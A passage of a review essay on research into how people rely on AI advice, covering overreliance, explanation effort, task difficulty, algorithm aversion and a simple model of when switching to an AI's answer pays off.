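Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this view in five experiments with 731 online workers, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants saw a maze with an AI's suggestion and had to say which of four exits the starting point led to. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could fix its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants saw the AI make two mistakes in ten training mazes, but the interface showed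 neither its overall accuracy nor its confidence.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze: easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50). Half the participants did a mix of 30 easy and medium mazes, with six wrong suggestions from the AI. The other half did 15 hard ones, with three wrong suggestions. Within each half, some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

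| Maze | Overreliance with the suggestion alone | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion without the path, relative to the odds with it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Lowest | 1.2 times (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium | Odds about 53 times those on easy mazes (13 to 240) | 2.5 times (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard | Highest | 5.7 times (2.4 to 16) |

(The odds are conversions of the published estimates, which appear to be differences in log-odds. One interval in a later experiment extends to 154, so they cannot be percentage points.)

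An odds ratio of 53 would raise an overreliance rate of 2% on easy mazes to about 50% on medium mazes. The AI was wrong equally often at every difficulty level, so worse advice can't explain the rise in overreliance.

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort. On an easy maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can follow the path, so the path saves them no effort. On a hard maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit, so some people check a suggestion they would otherwise have accepted.

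The difference between the levels is less clear than that explanation suggests. People accepted few wrong suggestions on easy mazes even without the path, so it had little overreliance to reduce. The estimated effect on medium mazes is in the same direction as on hard ones, and the two intervals overlap widely. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, counts the medium mazes as a success in a caption but not in the text.

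### Easier explanations and higher pay

If effort matters, an explanation should help less when it is tedious to use. In the second experiment, 170 new participants got the AI's path in words ("left, up, right...") instead of a highlighted line. On both medium and hard mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times those of people who had seen the line. The written directions were no better than having no explanation. Since the words and the line describe the same path, the difference is good evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters, although the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

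They then made the mistakes easier to see. In one version for hard mazes, the line stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it turned blue beyond the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw the blue line, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. The blue line also does more than save effort, because it effectively marks the suggestion as wrong, and a system that could do that so reliably could correct its mistakes instead.

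In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high when the pay was low (interval 1.5 to 4.3). Highlighting the path reduced overreliance much more than raising the pay did, and leaving it out multiplied the odds by about 12.

The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Each of 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The smaller amount was adjusted after each choice to find where the participant valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, although each credit was worth twice as much on the medium mazes.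 They also gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Together, these results are strong evidence that effort influences how much people rely on AI when solving mazes, but it is less certain how far they apply to other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a reading task, in which people answered questions about either one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They attribute this to the five paragraphs adding little work, since many participants described skimming or searching for key words. That is plausible, but it means they chose mazes after a more ordinary task had failed to show the effect. In their pilot studies, small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, also affected the results.

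Explanations for mazes are also unusually easy to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand, and that "maybe we need to build some."

### Hard decisions that take no extra work

A large maze takes longer to solve than a small one, but anyone patient enough will find the exit. With many hard decisions, more time may not help. A doctor may find one scan obvious and another of the same size ambiguous, even after studying it for longer. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of difficulty "decision difficulty" and tests whether explanations reduce overreliance as it increases.

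The study's 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw the AI's answer above the text, but not its confidence. About half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that answer. The researchers measured overreliance using 14 biographies for which the AI's answer was wrong and most volunteers in a pre-study had disagreed with it.

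They based the difficulty score on how much people disagreed when working without AI. If $a$ is the share of people who chose the most common answer, the score is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

A biography scores 0 if everyone chooses the same profession, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies scored between 0.1 and 0.66. A biography that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy, so the score measures how clear the answer seems more than how often people are right.

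Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the AI, since more people choose the same wrong answer on their own when a biography is ambiguous. On easy decisions, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased and, by the published estimates, disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5. On the hardest biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers.

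This looks like the opposite of the maze result, where explanations helped on the hard cases, but much of the conflict goes away because the two explanations let people check different things. Users can see whether a path crosses a wall, whereas a highlight on the word "patients" shows what influenced the model without settling whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. In the first inequality, the path lowers $c$, the effort of checking, while ambiguity lowers $r$, the chance that checking reveals the mistake. If $r$ is close to zero, no check is worth making, however quick. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to verify the AI against.

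The two studies still disagree about easy cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that explanations add little when people can easily do the task themselves. Zhang and colleagues expected the same, but found that the AI misled people even on easy biographies and that the highlights helped. Their evidence is modest, though. The highlights' effect changed with difficulty, but the change was only just significant (p = 0.039). When they grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared people's answers with those given without AI, the highlights made no significant difference in any group.

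The biographies are also a problem for the effort view. Difficult ones took roughly as much work to read as easy ones, yet people accepted more wrong answers on them. Self-doubt explains that rise better than effort does. People also did not report weighing anything up. In an exit survey that 91 of them answered, how much they said they had thought about the AI's answer did not clearly vary with difficulty. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh effort against benefits unconsciously, which would fit these responses and may be true, but makes the theory harder to test.

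Research on other tasks also suggests that explanations help only if they make checking easier. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People overrelied less when they had links to sources or when the wrong explanations contained inconsistencies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that an AI's hints helped when, for example, they narrowed a long text to one claim. The hints failed when checking them took more effort than the person had put into their first answer.

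*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a result that fits the effort view less well. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Each was given an AI's solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, even though they leave the user with more work than full ones. A defender of this view can reply that a partial explanation draws people into the task, or makes accepting the answer less comfortable. But if both easier and harder explanations can reduce overreliance, the theory needs to predict which will do so on a given task.

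### Where people look and what they hand over

If people accept advice on hard tasks to save effort, we might expect them to only glance at it. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, used an eye tracker to measure how long people look at a suggestion. They analysed data from 35 participants, who saw a structure of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. The view from below was much harder. In practice rounds without AI, participants got 49% of the squares right for that view, compared with 99% for the view from above.

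The AI's grid appeared after the participant clicked four squares. Depending on the group, the AI got 100%, 97.5% or 49% of the squares right on average, but participants did not know which AI they had. They spent 17% of their looking time on the suggestion in the harder task and 13% in the easier one. The difference arose soon after the suggestion appeared, when the figures were 17% and 9%.

When people looked at the suggestion for longer, they may have been checking it more carefully or copying it, since they had to enter the colours square by square. The correlation between looking time and agreement with the AI doesn't show which they were doing. Cao and Huang call the correlation strong, but at 0.19, looking time accounts for only about 4% of the variation in agreement.

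Difficulty had no significant overall effect on how closely people's final grids matched the AI's. But this measure includes squares that people would have filled in correctly without the AI, and in the easy task that was nearly all of them. With the perfect AI, final grids matched the suggestion on 98% of squares across both tasks. On the harder view, people had filled in only 49% of squares correctly on their own, so they must have taken many of the matching squares from the AI.

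The results from the group whose AI was 97.5% accurate are harder to explain by a wish to save effort. Their agreement with the AI fell from 96% on the easy view to 83% on the hard one. Copying the suggestion would have been less work and more accurate, but some people evidently kept incorrect squares of their own.

People also held on to work they could have avoided in *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). In two experiments, 52 students tracked moving targets among identical-looking objects on a screen. Each round had six targets, and the students chose how many to track, gaining a point for each one they identified and losing a point for each mistake. Working alone, they chose about 3.4 targets on average. When a computer tracked the rest, they chose about 2.4, and their own accuracy rose from roughly 94% to 97%.

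Handing over one target suggests that people do use algorithms to reduce their mental load. But the computer never made a mistake, so the students would have scored at least as well by handing over all six. In the second experiment, the researchers told students that the computer was flawless, and they still kept 2.2 targets on average. That was not significantly fewer than the 2.7 in the first experiment, though with 26 people in each, the comparison can't rule out a moderate effect. Wahn and colleagues suggest that the students didn't want to sit idle, or felt they should do the task they had been paid for. People therefore don't always want to avoid effort. The study also tested delegation, which involves no suggestion to accept or check, and it didn't vary how hard the tracking was.

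### Telling effort from doubt

Unsure people switch to an AI's answer more often than confident people do, which is consistent with the effort view. The view's distinctive prediction is that equally confident people will accept fewer suggestions when checking is easier or the stakes are higher. None of these experiments measured confidence in a first answer and then compared equally confident people when checking took different amounts of effort. Random assignment can allow a similar comparison, because it makes the groups equally confident on average before the effort or stakes change.

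The 1-cent and 50-cent mazes come closest to such a test. The same people did the same kind of maze at both rates, in random order, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake. People's doubts about their own ability don't alone predict this, since a larger bonus gives them no reason to think they are more able. They may well have felt more confident after working harder on the maze, but that confidence would have resulted from the effort.

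The results on easier checking agree with the prediction but are harder to interpret, because a highlighted path both makes checking easier and gives people evidence about whether the AI is right. Comparing the highlighted path with the written directions partly avoids this problem, since both contain the same evidence.

Overreliance has also fallen with larger rewards in tasks other than mazes. Shaw and Nave (2026) had 1,372 people across three experiments solve reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, which is still less than half. The experiment didn't test the bonus and the feedback separately, and feedback alone could have taught people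 that the assistant made mistakes. Another of the experiments gave half of the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should make checking harder. The time limit lowered accuracy, and faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without it.

Holstein and colleagues paid some participants directly for the effort of solving a task themselves. Their 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They could accept the AI's answer at once or go to another screen and classify the image themselves. Unlike in the maze studies, everyone saw how confident the AI was, in four bands from very low to very high. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving images where the AI had low confidence.

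| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without trying the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then entered the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Acceptance fell sharply, as the effort view predicts, but part of the fall was only apparent, because many people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer. Some said they did it for the bonus. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people tend to do better than the AI, but both bonuses made people accept less often on images where the AI tends to do better. Paying for independent work rather than for right answers can therefore produce underreliance.

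The influence of effort also depends on when people see the suggestion. In the crowd-counting experiments of Bogert and colleagues, participants had done most of the work before any advice appeared, so effort can't easily explain why they gave it more weight on hard photographs. In the maze experiments, participants saw the suggestion from the start, and accepting it could spare them the whole search. Much of the evidence for self-doubt comes from experiments in which participants answer before seeing advice, while the best evidence for effort comes from an experiment in which they don't have to answer first. Effort probably has more influence in workplaces where people also see the suggestion from the start.

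## The view that hard or uncertain tasks turn people away from AI

Research on forecasting suggests that people can become less willing to accept an algorithm's advice as tasks get harder, although self-doubt and the wish to save effort should make them accept more. Even the best algorithm will often be wrong about something as hard to predict as next quarter's sales, and people may then prefer to rely on a person, often themselves.

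This research began with algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's (2014) term for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human forecaster. By "algorithm" they meant any evidence-based forecasting rule or formula, including simple statistical models. When an algorithm fails to predict an outcome, a person will usually fail too, so the algorithm's mistakes alone are no reason to choose the person. Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offered an explanation for the aversion in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020).

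### How a worse forecaster can look better

They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains, the gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the gap between forecasts off by 10 and 12.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, expresses this as a penalty that depends on the size of the error, $e$:

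$$P(e) = e^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, every unit of error counts equally. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each additional unit counts for less than the one before, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, people care only about whether the forecast was exactly right. In the following invented example, $\alpha$ is one half, so the penalty is the square root of the error.

| | Predictable outcome | Unpredictable outcome |
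|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's error | Always 1 | Always 9 |
| Person's error | 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 4 | 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 15 |
| Average error | Algorithm 1, person 3 | Algorithm 9, person 11.25 |
| Average penalty | Algorithm 1, person 1.5 | Algorithm 3, person about 2.9 |

The algorithm has the lower average error in both columns, and its lead is slightly larger when the outcome is unpredictable. But in that case the person has the lower average penalty, because the person is sometimes exactly right, the algorithm never is, and being off by 15 doesn't feel much worse than being off by 9.

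The example overstates human accuracy, since few people could be exactly right a quarter of the time about something unpredictable. But the theory only requires people to believe that they are more likely than the algorithm to be exactly right. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything."

Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. Someone who wins a prize only for an exact answer has good reason to choose the erratic forecaster, but a shop that loses money on every unsold loaf does not.

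### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst and Bharti tested this view in nine studies with 4,820 participants. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model that was more likely to be perfect, even though the models they chose between had the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, people preferred the model with the best chance of a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off.

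In the main test, the researchers assigned people to forecasting tasks that differed in how predictable the outcomes were, and had them choose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as outcomes became less predictable, as any forecaster's would. People chose their own predictions more often in the less predictable tasks. According to Chicago Booth, they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

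People may also reject a better algorithm because they compare it with a target instead of with themselves. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants expected the algorithm to outperform them but still stuck with human forecasting after learning that the algorithm didn't usually meet their performance goal. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. Unpredictable tasks make ambitious targets hard to reach, so this habit would turn people away from algorithms even without diminishing sensitivity to error.

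In remarks quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti point out that better technology would not overcome people's reluctance to use AI for uncertain tasks. If part of the outcome is chance, an algorithm can already be as good as possible and still disappoint its users.

Later work supports the claim that people care most about being exactly right. In one of Dietvorst's 16 studies, about 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number for the next one. The flowers had 3.2 spotted petals on average, and the most common number was 5. About 68% of participants answered within half a petal of 5, which had the best chance of being exactly right, although 4 would have had a lower average error. In the two studies that tested numerical skill, people who were better with numbers were more likely to answer this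 way, so confusion doesn't explain the result well. But these studies didn't test whether uncertainty makes people prefer a human forecaster.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021), a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept from algorithms. It also found no link between that number and people's appetite for risk. This is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because the survey asked about the number of wrong decisions, not the size of each error. A forecast off by 12 may feel about as bad as one off by 10, but if a bank wrongly refuses 12 loans instead of 10, two more people are harmed.

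The same distinction limits how far the theory applies. When a question has one right answer and no partial credit, such as which exit a maze leads to, every error is the same size. Someone who wants the best chance of being right should follow whoever is right more often, even if neither is right often. Diminishing sensitivity can therefore explain why people reject a sales forecast, but not why they would reject a better classifier on ambiguous cases. Dietvorst and Bharti suggest that their findings extend to medical decisions. That is plausible for estimating how long a patient will live, but less so for choosing between two diagnoses.

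### Advice on one decision at a time

Bogert and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when judging harder photographs of crowds, but they acknowledge earlier experiments in which difficulty either had no effect on people's preference for algorithms or reduced their reliance on them. The experiments that found no effect conflict with little of this evidence, because most of the increase also occurred when the advice came from other people. Difficulty could make people more open to any advice without changing which adviser they prefer.

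People often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from another person, but this preference weakens when they must choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and Bharti's main test involved a choice of this kind.

A closer challenge to their result comes from a business game. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, had online participants manage a bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. Participants didn't know these ranges and had to judge the uncertainty from experience. In 30 of the rounds, most of them entered their own order, saw an AI's recommendation and chose between the two.

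The 263 people facing the wide range of demand adopted the AI's order in 48.3% of rounds, compared with 37.5% for the 253 facing the narrow range. This is the reverse of what Dietvorst and Bharti found, although in both experiments the uncertainty came from chance in the outcome. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who can't work out cause and effect lose confidence in their own decisions. The wide-range group also had more to gain from the AI. Following every recommendation would have raised their earnings by about 27%, compared with only 3% for the other group. They were therefore right to use the AI more, but they still followed it too rarely.

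The effect of uncertainty changed over time, which the average doesn't show. At first, people with unpredictable demand used the AI much more than those with stable demand, but the gap shrank by about 1.1 percentage points per round. The fitted trends cross around round 30 of the game, five rounds before the recommendations stopped. A shorter experiment would have found a larger positive effect of uncertainty on AI use, and a longer one might have found a negative effect in its later rounds.

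Altintas and colleagues think that participants judged the AI by how close each order came to that day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over many days. If so, they wanted near-perfect forecasts, like Dietvorst and Bharti's participants, but became disappointed only after several weeks of simulated trading. Their trust ratings fit this account. Both groups began at about 4.4 or 4.5 on a seven-point scale, but the group with unpredictable demand, which relied on the AI more, ended at 3.8, while the other ended at 4.8.

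### Planning a trip alone or with a partner

Two trip-planning experiments from Delft University of Technology seem to disagree about the effect of difficulty. Both varied complexity, meaning how much information a task involves, and uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable its outcome is. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) found that its 258 participants tended to rely more on the AI when tasks were complex and uncertain. Less of that reliance was appropriate, and trust in the AI didn't change.

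Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, put 256 people into pairs. In each of three tasks, a pair had to find the best of ten routes. Complex tasks had eight constraints instead of four. In uncertain tasks, participants saw probabilities or ranges for things like traffic and weather instead of exact values. Participants first chose a route alone and then discussed their choices in a chat. After the AI suggested a route, they agreed on a final answer. The AI was wrong on one of the three tasks.

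| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' first answers that were right | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers that were right | 91% | 51% |
| Pairs' final answers that matched the AI's | 65% | 43% |

Uncertainty clearly reduced agreement with the AI. Agreement was also lower on complex tasks (51%) than on simple ones (56%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The paper's abstract nevertheless associates both uncertainty and complexity with more disagreement.

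Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the pairs resisted advice, because people's first answers differ from the AI's more often on harder tasks. Suppose first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, and people rarely picked the AI's wrong route by themselves. They would then have started with the AI's answer on about 58% of low-uncertainty tasks (87% of two-thirds) and 30% of high-uncertainty ones. Final agreement was about 7 points higher than this on low-uncertainty tasks and 13 points higher on high-uncertainty ones, which would mean that people moved towards the AI more under uncertainty. These assumptions may be wrong, especially if the AI's wrong routes looked plausible. But the published agreement rates are compatible with either more or less switching on uncertain tasks, so the results for pairs may not contradict those for individuals.

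If the disagreement is real, discussion could explain it. Two people can support each other's doubts about the AI, and a partner offers a second opinion. Pairs also took longer to decide after seeing the advice when the task was uncertain (108 seconds against 91). Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that uncertainty left the pairs with more viewpoints to reconcile. But they did not analyse what the partners wrote to each other, and they cite a study by Chiang and colleagues (2023) in which groups assessing the risk of reoffending overrelied on AI more than individuals did.

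The AI was right two-thirds of the time. The pairs were right 91% of the time when uncertainty was low but 51% when it was high, so on the uncertain tasks they would have done better by always following the AI.

### Seeing the AI fail

Difficulty can also reduce reliance indirectly, because an AI usually makes more mistakes on hard tasks and people who see those mistakes may stop using it. Mistakes on problems that look easy may discourage use more than mistakes on problems that most people couldn't solve.

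In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

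The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). The standard error was about a cent, so errors on easy diagrams could still have lowered bids by two or three cents, about as much as two additional errors did. Errors on easy diagrams did significantly lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be.

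When the tool made five errors in ten instead of one, bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20. Using it was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five to someone who expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Bids were therefore far too low after one error and nearly right after five. Caution about losing money, or doubts about writing a good prompt, could explain low bids in general. But these people reacted less strongly to additional errors than algorithm aversion might suggest.

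Anthis and colleagues had reason to expect that easy errors would do more harm, citing work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which a model's mistakes lowered people's estimates of its accuracy more when the task was labelled "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible". The two results are compatible, because Papenmeier and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy, while Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay. Anthis and colleagues also showed participants the percentage of errors before they bid, so participants had less need to infer the tool's accuracy from which tasks it failed.

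In those experiments, people saw the AI fail at the kind of task they were judging it on. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether an AI's errors on one task affect people's reliance on it for a different one. The 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they had a hint that wind mattered most and temperature not at all. For the hard crop, they had to work out the rule themselves. After seeing how well the AI had done on past cases for each crop, participants made their own predictions and could hand either one over to the AI without seeing its answer.

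When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, participants also used it less for the easy one, so they were not judging it separately on each task. They handed over the easy prediction 46% of the time when the AI was as good as possible on both crops, and 35% when it made those errors. In a second version, with a different pattern of random variation, the figures were 52% and 41%. The AI's predictions for the easy crop were equally good throughout. In the first version, with no systematic errors, they were off by about 2.5 on average, compared with 7.8 for the participants' own, so each prediction people made themselves was likely to cost them money.

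Errors on the easy crop had no such effect on the hard one. In some conditions, people handed over the hard prediction more often when the AI was bad at the easy one, perhaps because they saw it as a specialist in what they couldn't do. Neither this experiment nor the diagram experiment supports the intuition that an AI loses the most users by failing at something simple, and in the crop experiment, errors on the hard task put people off more than errors on the easy one.

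This experiment also bears on the preference for near-perfect forecasts. Some participants faced a small random error on every prediction, which made perfect forecasts very rare. Others faced a random error only one time in five, but it could be large. The average size of the error was about the same. By Dietvorst and Bharti's theory, the constant error should make people less willing to use the AI. Erlei and colleagues instead found moderate evidence that people handed over the hard prediction more often under constant error, apparently because they had less confidence in themselves. They handed over the easy prediction less often under constant error, at 46% compared with 52% under rare error when the AI was as good as possible on both crops. Self-doubt may therefore outweigh the wish for a perfect answer when people don't understand the task.

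### What could decide the direction

The experiments that varied difficulty or uncertainty differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What made the task harder | What people decided | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogert and colleagues | Larger crowds | How far to move towards a number they could see | More |
| Dietvorst and Bharti | Less predictable outcomes | Whether to use their own forecasts or an algorithm's | Less |
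| Altintas and colleagues | Less predictable demand | Whether to adopt an order they could see | More at first, then declining |
| Salimzadeh and colleagues, individuals | More information and less predictable outcomes | How to plan a trip, working alone | More |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, pairs | Ranges or probabilities instead of exact values | Which route to take, after discussion | Less agreement, switching unknown |

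Unpredictable outcomes reduced reliance on the algorithm in Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments but increased it in the bread shop, so unpredictability alone can't explain the difference. The kind of choice people faced is a more likely reason. Someone choosing between two forecasters has to imagine how each will perform, and can still hope that their own answer will be perfect. When people see a specific recommendation, they can compare it with an estimate they already doubt. This would also explain why difficulty increased the weight people gave to advice in the crowd experiments. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and in what people knew about the algorithm, so this explanation is still a guess.

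Seeing the AI make errors probably also affects whether people accept its suggestions. The decline in the bread shop suggests that uncertainty can first draw people to an AI and then drive them away as they see its errors. No experiment here randomly assigned people to see or not see the AI's results on hard cases, so it is unclear how much of that decline was due to the errors. The comparison between individuals and pairs is also incomplete, because no one has given both the same routes and measured how often they switched.

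All of this evidence concerns uncertainty in the task rather than in the model. Participants could see that demand varied or that traffic was hard to predict, but not how confident the AI was in a particular suggestion.

The bread shop would be a good setting for testing directly whether the kind of choice matters. Half of the managers could decide every day whether to adopt the AI's order, as in the original experiment, while the other half committed in advance to using either the AI's orders or their own for the whole month. If the kind of choice matters, unpredictable demand should make the first group use the AI more and the second group use it less. If both groups use it more, Dietvorst and Bharti's result must depend on something else, such as how much people had learned about the algorithm's errors before they chose.

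## Whether people accept most where the model is least reliable

If a model and its users find the same cases hard, the users will accept its suggestions most often where those suggestions are worst. This can happen even if the model's uncertainty is hidden, because users' own doubt is enough to make them accept more suggestions.

In the following invented example, people switch to the AI's answer in 20% of disagreements on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, regardless of the model's confidence.

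| | Model confident | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 16 switches in 80 disagreements | 4 in 20 |
| Hard cases | 15 in 30 | 35 in 70 |
| All cases | 31 in 110 (28%) | 39 in 90 (43%) |

Across all these cases, people switch more often when the model is unsure, but the model's confidence makes no difference among the easy cases or among the hard ones. The overall link arises because difficulty is a confounder that affects both the model's confidence and people's willingness to switch. Researchers can remove this link by comparing only cases that people find equally hard.

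How much the cases that are hard for people overlap with those that are hard for the model depends on the task. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The distortion made the task harder for both people and the classifier, and the classifier was often wrong on the images people were unsure about.

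The overlap was smaller in two trivia tournaments run by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) and reported in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They compared how often human players and AI agents got each question right. On 18% of the questions, both were right less than 40% of the time. The AIs did better by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions, and the people did better by that margin on 11%. The two were about equal on the rest. The question writers had deliberately targeted the weaknesses of both people and AIs, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

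### When accepting more is right

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as judging whether a review is genuine or fake. Let $a$ be the AI's chance of being right on a given kind of case, and $h$ the person's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so knowing that the person is wrong doesn't help predict whether the AI is wrong.

When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the person wrong in a share $a(1-h)$ of all cases, and the person is right and the AI wrong in a share $h(1-a)$. The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

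$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

| | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance the AI is right when they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 14% | 0.68 |
| Hard for both | 0.65 | 0.55 | 48.5% | 0.60 |
| Hard for the person only | 0.90 | 0.55 | 46% | 0.88 |

The person is right 55% of the time in both hard rows and would presumably feel equally doubtful in each. Compared with easy cases, a disagreement is a much better reason to switch when the case is hard only for the person, but a slightly worse one when it is hard for the AI too. Difficulty alone is therefore no reason to switch more often. The choice should depend on how accurate the AI is compared with the person, and someone who can't see the model's uncertainty doesn't know which hard row applies.

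The chance is above one half in all three rows because the AI is more accurate than the person in each. If the AI's accuracy in the middle row were 0.55 and the person's were 0.65, the chance would fall to 0.40, and switching would usually be a mistake.

People also know more than their average accuracy, because they are surer of some answers than others. Let $c$ be the chance that the person's answer to this question is right. Leaving effort aside, the person should switch if $c$ is less than $a$. On an easy case, where the AI is right 95% of the time, people should give up any answer they are less than 95% sure of. On a case that is hard for both, they should keep an answer they are 70% sure of. So at the same level of confidence, people should switch less readily when a case is hard for both than when it is easy. They may still switch more often on hard cases, because they will more often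 be very unsure.

So far the person either switches or doesn't, without any feel for whether a suggestion is good. *Beyond AI advice* adds this ability to a similar model by giving people one rate of switching to right suggestions and another rate of switching to wrong ones. Call these $r$ and $w$. Advice then changes the person's accuracy by

$$a(1-h)\,r - h(1-a)\,w$$

For someone who can't tell good suggestions from bad, $r$ and $w$ are equal, and the expression becomes the switching rate times $(a-h)$. Accepting more suggestions then helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate. In Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting result, people seemed unable to tell correct from doubled counts on hard photographs, so taking more advice could still help them, but only if the adviser was more accurate than they were on those photographs.

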